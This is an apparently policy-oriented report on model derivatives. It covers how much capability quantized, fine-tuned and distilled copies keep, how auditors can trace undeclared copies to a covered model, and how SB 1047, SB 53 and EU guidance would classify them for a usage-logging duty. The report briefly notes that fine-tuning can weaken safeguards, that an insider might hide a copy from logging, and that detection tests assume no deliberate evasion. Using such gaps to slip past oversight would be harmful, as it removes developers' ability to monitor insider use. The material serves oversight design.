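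Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on programming and mathematics. Full fine-tuning improved the models substantially more in the area they were trained on, while LoRA preserved more of their ability in other areas. They also found that the changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical LoRA allows. In the example above, that would mean a rank of 160 to 1,600. At 1,600, B and A would contain 39% as many numbers as W, so much of LoRA's saving would be gone.

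Losing old skills while learning new ones is called forgetting, and LoRA reduces it without preventing it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) tested ways to limit it in Llama 3.1 8B, including a penalty that researchers can adjust to favour the new skill or protect the old ones. A rival method, Flat-LoRA, recovered at most about 0.7 percentage points of the lost ability.

Fine-tuning on unsuitable examples can do more harm than quantization. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, a technical report from NVIDIA, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) tried to repair models that had lost ability at 4 bits. One was AceReason, a 7-billion-weight model that reinforcement learning had made good at mathematics and programming. Its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems fell by 4.8 points, from 63.5 to 58.7, when it was converted from 16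 bits to 4. Fine-tuning it on the kind of example answers it had learned from before its reinforcement learning lowered the score by another 12.6 points, to 46.1. The same treatment raised the score of another model, Llama Nemotron Super, from 32.3 to 41.5. The result depends on how well the new examples match what the model has already learned.

Unlike quantization, fine-tuning can also raise retention above 100%, and an average over many tests can hide this. For example, a parent might score 60 on each of eleven tests, one of which measures hacking. After fine-tuning on hacking problems, the derivative scores 75 on that test and 55 on the other ten. Its average is 56.8, so it seems to have kept 95% of the parent's ability, but its hacking score is 25% higher. A developer that exempts fine-tuned models from the logging duty because their average has fallen may exempt the specialised ones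 that most need a log.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

### Distillation from probabilities and from text

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. The most direct form of distillation trains the student to produce the same probabilities as the teacher. Xin and colleagues measure the difference with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

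Loss = Σ p_teacher(y) × log(p_teacher(y) / p_student(y))

The sum runs over every possible next token, y. Suppose there are only three, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is

0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) = 0.085

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this for each token in the training text.

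This method gives the student a lot of information per token, because the student learns the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative. It requires the teacher's probabilities, which a developer has for its own models but outside customers usually don't have in full. The other common method needs only the text of the teacher's answers. The student trains on them as it would on any other text, learning to give each token a high probability.

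A student model trained only on the teacher's answers gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the answers. The teacher calculates the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens, and training moves the student towards tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability.

### From weak imitations to strong students

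Early evidence suggested that models distilled from another model's text mostly picked up its style rather than its capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. People who compared the answers rated the imitations' about as highly as ChatGPT's. But on more targeted tests, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

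DeepSeek reported very different results in January 2025. It used its reasoning model R1 to generate training data for smaller Qwen and Llama models. According to Liu and colleagues, these models were trained on 800,000 curated examples. DeepSeek reported that R1, which has 671 billion weights, scored 97.3 on MATH-500, 71.5 on GPQA Diamond and 65.9 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3, 62.1 and 57.2, which is 97%, 87% and 87% of R1's scores with about a twentieth of the weights.

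When Liu and colleagues tested that student themselves, it scored 96.4, 65.2 and 54.9, so DeepSeek's figures seem roughly right. They also found that smaller students scored much lower. Across their five tests, the 32-billion-weight student averaged 74.5 and the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 48.7. On LiveCodeBench, the two students scored 54.9 and 16.0.

The change since 2023 probably has two main causes. R1's examples contained long worked solutions, so the students could learn how to solve a problem as well as what a good answer looks like. The Qwen and Llama models they started from were also much stronger than those available two years earlier. Part of the sceptical finding still holds, because the R1 students were tested mainly on the kinds of problem they had trained on. Their high scores in mathematics and programming do not show that they have R1's knowledge of other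 subjects.

A model can also be both distilled and quantized. At 4 bits, the 32-billion-weight student kept about 98% of its 16-bit score on GPQA Diamond and 96% on LiveCodeBench. Multiplying these figures by the share of R1's score that the 16-bit student kept gives roughly 85% and 83% of R1's scores. The 4-bit student's file is under 2% of the size of R1 at 16 bits.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, gives a way to predict a student model's performance from the available compute and how it is divided between student and teacher. If a teacher already exists, or will have many students, distillation gives better results than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does as well or better. For a single student whose teacher does not yet exist, ordinary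 training is the better choice.

A frontier developer already has a teacher in the covered model, so on a modest budget its staff are likely to get a better small model by distilling that model than by training one from scratch. Many of the developer's small models will therefore probably be derivatives, including those its staff make for ordinary reasons.

Some of the best results from 2026 come from distilling a model into its own 4-bit copy. Xin and colleagues did this to recover capability lost in quantization. Llama Nemotron Super, with 49 billion weights, scored 46.0 on AIME 2025 at 16 bits and 32.3 after conversion to 4 bits, or 70% of the 16-bit score. After distillation from the 16-bit version, the 4-bit copy scored 45.6, or 99%. On GPQA Diamond, distillation raised the copy's score from 93% to 97% of the 16-bit score.

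The repaired copy also behaved much like the original, with a divergence of 0.004 by the formula above. A copy that the team instead fine-tuned on example answers had a divergence of 0.311, even though it predicted those answers as accurately as the original did. Two models can therefore do equally well on an average measure and still respond quite differently.

The repair needed about 0.3 billion tokens of training text for this model, and up to 6 billion for others in the report. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running the teacher takes two. At that rate, 0.3 billion tokens would require about 0.004% of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on 10 trillion tokens. That is little enough compute that a developer could routinely do this for internal copies.

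The repaired scores may be slightly optimistic. NVIDIA created the 4-bit format and sells the chips that use it, and for each repair the team chose among ten versions by their scores on the same tests it reported. But such bias would hardly explain a rise from 32.3 to 45.6.

Distillation repaired a skill that the training text didn't cover. When Xin and colleagues distilled the 4-bit AceReason using only programming text, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 58.7 to 62.0, the same score as with programming and mathematics text together. This is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' findings, since the 4-bit model started with nearly all of the teacher's mathematical skill and needed only small corrections. A small student that never had the skill would probably need examples of it.

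### How many queries outsiders have used

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for use in training |
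| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use |

These are Anthropic's own figures and accusations. The company says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It doesn't say how much better the resulting models became, so the figures measure the developers' effort, not how much of Claude's capability their models kept. The number of exchanges also isn't the number of training examples, because some requests asked Claude to grade answers or create tasks for reinforcement learning.

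The R1 students were trained on 800,000 examples, about a twentieth of the 16 million exchanges, so distilling a useful student does not require as many exchanges as the largest of these efforts used. Anthropic distinguishes distillation from normal use by looking for huge numbers of similar requests that concentrate on a few valuable skills. A developer's own usage log should show the same pattern if someone inside the company distils a covered model.

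### Losses on long autonomous tasks

Most of the retention figures above come from questions that a model answers in one attempt. An AI agent takes many steps, sees the results and tries again. Agent tests can therefore hide damage from quantization, because the agent may correct its mistakes before the test records a score.

Mehboob and colleagues gave coding agents competition problems and let them run their programs up to five times. None of the four models showed a statistically significant loss of capability when quantized to 4 bits, but the way a model solved problems could change considerably. Over three rounds of tests, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 17 problems without running any code at 16 bits, and none after quantization with AWQ. The number it solved by running and revising its code rose from 10 to 25.

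The largest Qwen model solved 13.9% of the problems at 16 bits and 10.7% after AWQ, a retention of 77%. The drop was not statistically significant, but it could still be a real loss. The agents solved few of these hard problems at any precision, so the margin of error around the 77% is wide.

In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that quantization caused damage that did not show in the final score. They tested agents that help simulated customers of a shop or a telephone company. In the telephone test, the 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 succeeded in 66.7% of episodes at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allowed ten failed calls before it ended an episode, so the model usually had time to recover. Counting every episode with more than two failed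 calls as a failure widened the gap in success rate between the 16-bit and 4-bit models from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points.

This happened to a significant extent in only two of the ten combinations of model and test, and it was much milder in the second. Quantization generally made existing mistakes more frequent and created almost no new kinds. Qwen3.6, which rarely called a missing tool at 16 bits, was just as reliable at 4 bits. Prompting Gemma to diagnose and correct each failed call removed the damage. An insider using a 4-bit copy could therefore expect a success rate close to the parent's where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

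Compression causes larger losses on some other tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports a finding by Dong and colleagues that 4-bit compression reduced scores on planning workflows and using tools by 1% to 3%, but accuracy in real-world applications by 10% to 15%.

A small loss of accuracy on each step can become a large loss over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake makes the whole task fail. If the parent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task in 37% of attempts. A derivative that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 13%. The derivative therefore retains 99% of the parent's success rate on single steps but only 36% on the whole task. Real agents can often undo a mistake, so the true figure should usually lie between the two.

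The table collects the results for each kind of derivative. Most of its retention figures are averages over short tests, so they may overstate how much capability a derivative keeps on long autonomous tasks.

| Derivative | Retention measured | Compute needed | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | About 99–100% on average | No training | Very little, with occasional exceptions on long inputs |
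| 4-bit copy | Usually 97–100% on reasoning tests with GPTQ or AWQ; 70% on AIME in one harsher 4-bit format | No training; often a few hundred samples of text | Accuracy on long inputs and in languages other than English; reliable tool calls in some models |
| 4-bit copy repaired by distillation | 97–99% for Llama Nemotron Super on mathematics and science | 0.3 to 6 billion tokens of training | A little accuracy on hard questions |
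| 3-bit copy | From 55% to 100%, depending on model, method and test | No training; often a few hundred samples of text | Hard mathematics, tool use over several turns, speed |
| Fine-tuned model | Can exceed 100% in the trained area; varies elsewhere | Depends on the data; LoRA trains far fewer numbers | Skills that the new examples don't exercise |
| Distilled student | 87–97% for the 32-billion-weight R1 student; much less for very small ones | Training on 800,000 examples for the R1 students, plus running the teacher to produce them | Hard programming problems; probably skills outside the training examples |

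## Whether an undeclared derivative can be traced to its parent

Under an inheritance rule, the developer has to know which models came from a covered one. It can learn this from a record that someone wrote when making the model, or by examining the model later. Suppose the researcher never registers her 4-bit copy, and an auditor finds the file on her test machine. The file's hash matches nothing on record, so the auditor has to compare the copy's weights or answers with those of the covered models.

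Most research on comparing a model with its suspected parent concerns companies that suspect someone else of reusing their model. An auditor inside a developer has an easier job, because the developer holds the weights of its covered models, often with earlier checkpoints, and can run any of its models on any prompt. Chang and colleagues see examining the models as a complement to written records. It can reveal inconsistencies in the records and show which models need a closer look.

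### What stays the same in the weights

Quantization and ordinary fine-tuning usually change each weight only slightly. A measure that tolerates small changes can therefore recognise a copy when a hash can't. One such measure is cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers, a and b:

cosine = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

Identical lists have a cosine of 1, and long lists of unrelated numbers centred on zero have a cosine close to 0. For the four weights in the earlier rounding example, the cosine between the original and rounded values is 0.999 at 4 bits and 0.995 at 3 bits.

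Cisco compares five features of the weights in its Model Provenance Kit, the tool that accompanies its definition of descent.

| Feature | What the kit compares | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between tokens | How similar the model's internal representations of selected tokens are to one another | The pattern is unique to a training run and survives fine-tuning |
| Sizes of token representations | How many are large and how many small | They reflect how often words appeared in training |
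| Normalisation layers | Small sets of weights that rescale numbers inside the model | They stay stable during fine-tuning |
| Energy of each layer | The overall size of the weights, from the first layer to the last | It differs between training runs, even with the same architecture |
| Weight values | Weights in corresponding layers | Independently trained models show almost no correlation |

Other methods use singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) computes them for one type of matrix and reports high similarity among related models and clear separation from unrelated ones. *SELF* (2025) reports identifying a merged model as related to the models it was made from.

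Some features last better than others. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several methods on altered models. Two weight-based methods gave clearly lower scores for some fine-tuned models, while another method's scores stayed close to 1 for all of them. A developer can also embed an identifying pattern in a covered model before staff use it. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that such patterns remained readable after quantization and, in most models, after fine-tuning on two public datasets.

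Similar weights show that two models have a common origin, but not that one is the parent of the other. If a developer fine-tunes ten models from one pretrained checkpoint and only one is covered by the logging duty, the other nine will resemble it without descending from it. Chang and colleagues took the direction of descent from release documents, not from similarity scores. An auditor could use the dates of files and training runs for the same purpose.

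In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), Shang, Li and colleagues try to distinguish a model's true parent from its other close relatives. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights the parent had at the start of its own training. This produces a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. If the claimed parent is the real one, the responses of the child and the third model should together account for the parent's responses. This is a necessary condition, so failing the check counts against the claimed parent, but passing it doesn't prove descent.

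### How a score becomes a verdict

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* combines the five comparisons into a weighted average, according to its documentation. A score above 0.75 is a high-confidence match, one above 0.65 and up to 0.75 is a weak match, and anything lower is no match. Cisco describes the results as strong evidence, but not absolute proof.

If the kit can't compute one of the five scores, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it averages the rest. Suppose the five scores are weighted equally and are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.70, a weak match. Without the last score, the average is 0.80, a high-confidence match based on less evidence. An auditor should therefore look at the separate scores as well as the average.

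The kit also has a shortcut that would be unreliable for comparing a developer's own models. It first compares the settings that describe each model's architecture and, if they are close enough, reports a confirmed match without using the weight scores. But Cisco's own Constitution says that a common architecture doesn't make two models related, and a developer may well train several models from scratch with the same design. The shortcut doesn't wrongly match every such pair, since Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2. Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by ranking models on their weight scores alone, and an audit of internal models should do the same.

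### Cisco's results

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, using a single cut-off of 0.70, and reports that it misclassified four of the 111. Help Net Security gives the accuracy as 96.4%, the precision (the share of reported matches that were real) as 98.1%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as 0.963. These figures fit three missed derivatives and one false alarm:

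| | Kit reported a match | Kit reported no match |
|---|---|---|
| 55 related pairs | 52 | 3 |
| 56 unrelated pairs | 1 | 55 |

Recall, the share of true derivatives found, is then 52/55, or 94.5%. Help Net Security gives 94.6%, which may be a small rounding error. If all four errors had been missed derivatives, recall would be 92.7% and precision 100%. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in a model's structure, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the dimensions. This explains missed derivatives but doesn't obviously explain a false alarm.

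The kit found every derivative that someone had made by ordinary fine-tuning or quantization. It would therefore probably recognise the researcher's 4-bit copy.

The kit may perform worse on new models because, according to the documentation, Cisco weighted its features using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one it used to test the kit. The sample is also small, so one false alarm in 56 pairs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to almost 10%. False alarms add up when an auditor compares a model with many possible parents. At 1.8% per comparison, an unrelated model checked against 20 covered models would have about a 30% chance of matching at least one, if the errors were independent.

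Chang and colleagues used the kit to test whether a model's ancestry is still visible after another company has trained it further and released it. NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from its own. For each Nemotron model, the team listed the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184, of which 12.0% were Qwen models. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the lists for Qwen-based Nemotrons, 11.9% of the lists for those built from NVIDIA's own weights, and none of the lists for Llama-based ones.

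The documented ancestry is clear when models are compared in groups. But about four in five of the models most similar to an individual Qwen-based Nemotron were not Qwen models, although some may have been other Nemotrons with Qwen ancestry. A list of similar models can suggest where to look for a parent, but an auditor still needs records or a closer comparison to confirm the match.

### Tests that use only the model's answers

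*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for an auditor who can query a model but does not have its weights. The test gives the suspect model and a possible parent the same short random texts and counts how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also compares the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors. It reports a parent only if the suspect agrees with that parent significantly more often than with every control.

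Suppose the suspect agrees with a covered model on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) = 4.7

With ten controls, the strictest cut-off is about 2.6, so the result counts as a match. If the figures were 32% and 30%, z would be only 1.0. But with 10,000 prompts, the same two-point gap would give a z of 3.1 and count as a match, even though two models trained on similar text could easily differ by that much without either being the parent. In the experiments, precision fell and recall improved as the number of prompts rose.

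Across more than 600 public models, the test found 80% to 90% of derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real (its precision). The test depends on good controls, and precision fell below 10% with only four picked at random from a varied collection. Precision was close to 100% when the test checked one suspected parent at a time. A logging audit resembles this easier case, because the auditor already has a list of covered models.

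*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether one model descends from another. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 that the parent answers confidently but wrongly, and that an unrelated model rarely answers the same way. A descendant is likely to inherit these mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned derivative matched the parent's answers on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model matched 21. On 40 selected questions, the derivative matched 39 and the unrelated model matched 10.

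The team tested 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones. Nikolić and colleagues' method found only 19.4%, largely because the parent and suspect often received prompts in different formats. When every model received plain prompts, the older method ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma overall, but at the same 1% false-match rate Stemma found 89.8% of related pairs and the best rival found 81.6%. The plain-prompt comparison is more relevant to an internal audit because developers can control the prompt format for their own models.

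Checking one suspect model took 38 seconds. At that speed, an auditor could compare 1,000 models with one covered model in under 11 hours. But the models tested had at most 14 billion weights, and those in the earlier paper had at most 4 billion, so frontier models would take longer to check and might give different error rates.

Both papers also assume that nobody has changed the suspect model to defeat the test. Their error rates apply to ordinary copies like the researcher's, and may be too low for a copy that an insider is trying to hide. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

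### Recognising a student from its text

A distilled model (the student) may share no weights with its teacher, so comparing their weights would not link the two. If the student was built from an existing model, a weight test would identify that model instead of the teacher. Any evidence of the teacher has to come from how training on the teacher's text changed the student.

Chang and colleagues found a possible sign that training on another model's outputs leaves a detectable trace. They compared models' weights using Cisco's kit, and their behaviour when running using a method from the company VAIL. In the behaviour comparison, Qwen models made up 20.4% of the closest neighbours of the Nemotrons built from NVIDIA's own weights, although they made up 14.9% of VAIL's catalogue. The weight comparison showed no such excess. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could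 explain why the two methods gave different results, but so could differences between VAIL's and Cisco's catalogues.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, test for distillation directly. They measure how well a student predicts text written by each candidate teacher. On its own this is unreliable, because some teachers write text that any model can predict easily. They therefore compare the student with a reference model, usually an earlier checkpoint of the student:

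score = reference model's loss − student's loss

The loss measures how badly a model predicts each token, so a high score means that training made the student better at predicting the teacher's text. Suppose the student's loss fell from 1.10 to 0.80 on teacher A's text and from 0.65 to 0.60 on teacher B's. The student still predicts B's text better, but the score is 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so A is more likely to be its teacher.

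The team distilled small student models from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models that others had distilled.

An auditor examining a model of unknown origin has a harder problem, because the model may have no teacher among the covered models. On this task, the method detected 13 of the 19 students. It detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't.

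To measure false alarms, the team removed the true teacher from the candidates and checked whether the method wrongly named another. It never did when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it did for five of the 19 when they had used only students of other teachers. A developer could reduce false alarms by distilling a few test students from each covered model and using them to set the threshold.

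The method also needs the teacher's reasoning text. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method identified none of R1's students. A developer has the reasoning text of its own models, and often the earlier checkpoint too. If the checkpoint is missing from the records, a weight test might find the model the student started from, which could then serve as the reference. The experiments cover only students with one teacher in the last stage of training, so they don't show how well the method works when several teachers contribute.

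A positive result doesn't show how much ability a student gained from its teacher. In one experiment, the right teacher ranked first among the candidates after the student had trained on only 32 examples. That many examples can link the student to a covered model but are far too few to transfer most of the model's skills. If an inheritance rule set a minimum share of training data, deciding whether the student is covered would still require its training records.

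A developer could make distillation easier to recognise by marking a covered model's outputs. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) make the teacher more likely to produce tokens that will leave a detectable pattern in any student trained on its text. They report stronger detection than with earlier marking methods, even when the student's architecture is unknown, and little loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and programming. Rawat and colleagues note that later training can often weaken or remove such marks, so a student without a detectable mark may still have been trained on the covered model's outputs.

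### What to assume when the evidence is unclear

The Constitution treats doubtful pairs of models as unrelated. Cisco argues that wrongly linking two models can immediately lead to an accusation of breaking a licence or copying intellectual property, while other checks, such as manual review, can catch a missed link. The Constitution accepts three kinds of proof: official documents naming the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints, and authoritative third-party analysis. It does not accept statistical similarity alone. Shang and colleagues likewise put the burden of proof on the model owner who alleges copying.

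These reasons are much weaker for a logging duty. If an auditor wrongly decides that an internal model is a derivative, the developer keeps some unnecessary records but doesn't have to accuse anyone, withdraw the model or retrain it. If the auditor misses a derivative, other checks are less likely to catch the mistake, because the usage log is one of the main checks on insiders.

Suppose 1,000 internal models have no record of their parents, and 100 of them are derivatives of covered models. A test gives clear matches for 88% of the derivatives and 1% of the unrelated models, which are about Stemma's rates. The published results don't include a rate for doubtful cases, so this example assumes 9% for derivatives and 10% for unrelated models.

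| | Clear match | Doubtful | Clearly unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 derivatives | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| 900 unrelated models | 9 | 90 | 801 |

The default determines what happens to the 99 doubtful models:

| Doubtful models count as | Derivatives left out of the log | Unrelated models logged |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 12 | 9 |
| Derivatives | 3 | 99 |

Presuming descent adds nine more derivatives to the log, but also 90 more unrelated models. It is therefore the better default if missing one derivative is at least ten times as bad as logging one unrelated model. Ten false accusations for each extra derivative found would be hard to defend in a licensing dispute. The same ratio looks acceptable for logging, because light records for 90 models that each ran a million times would add only 45 GB. Keeping full text would be a greater burden, but the developer could stop once someone showed that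 the model was unrelated.

Presuming descent is harder to justify if staff register nearly everything. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were derivatives, the same rates would produce about one doubtful derivative for every 110 doubtful unrelated models. The clear matches would include about nine derivatives and ten unrelated models. A match is therefore a good reason to start logging a model, but not to accuse the person who made it.

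The developer should be able to overturn the presumption with evidence, such as records of a training run that started from random weights and a list of the data used in it. If checking this evidence took two hours per model, clearing all 99 unrelated models in the example would take one person about five weeks. As with other exemptions from the duty, clearing a model should need two approvals.

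## Whether training compute or cost can decide which derivatives count

A developer usually knows how much computing power went into making a derivative, even if it has neither tested the derivative nor traced its parent. Several laws use that amount, sometimes together with its cost, to decide which models carry legal duties. Some also define what happens when somebody modifies or distils such a model. The duties concern safety in general, such as testing, security and incident reporting, so applying the definitions to usage logs is an extension.

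Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 30 billion weights trained on 22 trillion tokens needs about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

To compare the laws, suppose a company trained a frontier model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and its staff then make three derivatives:

- a 4-bit copy
- a fine-tuned version, which takes a further 10^24 FLOP
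- a student with 30 billion weights, which starts from random weights and learns partly from ordinary text and partly from the parent's answers, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP and costing $6 million

At the same price per operation, the fine-tuning costs $1.5 million and the copy costs almost nothing.

A law can count all the compute behind a model's weights or only the compute spent on the latest change. The fine-tuned version has 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP under the first method and 10^24 under the second. The 4-bit copy has 5 × 10^26 under the first and roughly zero under the second.

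### SB 1047: a list of derivatives with a price attached

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill is formally called, used "covered model" for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, created a new covered model. Below that line, the bill had a separate category, the "covered model derivative", which included:

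- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The 4-bit copy fits the second item because the bill defined a post-training modification as changing a model's capabilities by any means. The fine-tuned version cost $1.5 million to fine-tune, so on a literal reading it is neither a new covered model nor a derivative. At the same price per operation, fine-tuning would cost over $10 million only if it used more than about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, and most fine-tuning uses far fewer.

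A regulator could reply that the fine-tuned version is itself a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because its weights contain the results of the parent's training. But on that reading the bill would hardly have needed separate provisions for fine-tuned models, and courts are reluctant to read a provision as redundant. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes any covered model retrained with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative in one passage, but includes the $10 million condition elsewhere.

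The bill's definition of fine-tuning is also a problem because it covers any adjustment of a model's weights by exposing the model to additional data. NVIDIA's repair method, which distils a model into its own 4-bit copy, does this at low cost. The repaired copy might therefore not have counted as a derivative, even though it works better than a plain 4-bit copy, which would have counted.

The student doesn't fit the list easily either, because every item is a copy of a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the items on post-training modifications and other software could have included distillation, but it is hard to call a network with entirely different weights a copy. A draft from May 2024 would have handled the student better. They report that it also covered models that someone could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26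 operations in 2024, but the final version left this out.

Despite these gaps, SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to shut down every derivative it controlled. The developer would also have had to report theft or unauthorised access involving a derivative's weights if the incident increased the risk of a critical harm. To do either reliably, the developer would have needed an inventory much like the register that an inheritance rule requires.

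In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, or should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

### SB 53: one running total

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it does not list derivatives. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The law sets no minimum cost per model, although some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

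A running total covers models that cross the threshold in stages. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. It would not have become a covered model under SB 1047 because, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, the bill counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already above the threshold.

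The fine-tuned version in the example is clearly a frontier model, at 5.01 × 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't mention quantization, but the most natural reading includes the 4-bit copy, since rounding the weights doesn't reduce the compute used to train them. A logging rule could remove any doubt by explicitly including quantized copies.

The student falls outside the definition because its own training compute is 4 × 10^24, only 4% of the threshold. Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged, so it is hard to describe as a modification of the teacher, and nothing else in the definition adds the teacher's compute. If the student started from an existing model instead of random weights, that model's compute would be added, but the total might still be below the threshold. For example, a starting model of 5 × 10^25 would bring the total to 5.4 × 10^25.

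### The EU: the same model for its provider

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the act. They don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission says distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. The provider's 4-bit copy and fine-tuned version are therefore both the original model, regardless of how much compute they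 took.

Of the definitions compared here, this one suits a logging duty best, because a developer can't end its duties by altering the model. But the words "on behalf of the provider" would need changing, because an insider who makes a copy for private purposes arguably isn't acting for the developer. A logging rule should cover derivatives made by anyone who gets access through the developer.

The guidelines are less clear about the student. Since the Commission lists distillation among the ways a provider develops a model, the student might belong to its teacher's lifecycle. But under the annex on counting compute, providers that distill a student need not include the compute used to train its parent model, which suggests that the student can be a separate model with its own total. The two passages could be reconciled if a student starts a new lifecycle only when it has its own large pre-training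 run. The student in the example would then be a separate model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for presuming systemic risk.

The annex does count the compute used to generate training text that isn't public, including text the developer later discards. At two operations per weight per token, a teacher with 1 trillion weights uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 1 trillion tokens. It would have to generate 3 trillion tokens to raise the student's total from 4 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. If the developer kept only a tenth of that text, the student would train on 300 billion tokens, but the compute for all 3 trillion would count. The total includes the compute used to run the teacher, but not the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train it.

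According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law-firm commentary, notes that this is an indicative criterion and never applies to the original provider. For the model in the example, the threshold is 1.67 × 10^26 FLOP, and an outside company could use 100 times as much compute as the example's fine-tuning did without reaching it.

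Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed figures apply when the original model's compute is unknown. For models with systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. An outsider who fine-tunes such a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore become a provider if the original's compute is secret, but not if it is public.

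The European Commission expects to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology and practice change. On 1 May 2026, the only version on the download page was still the July 2025 text.

### New York: a price for distillation

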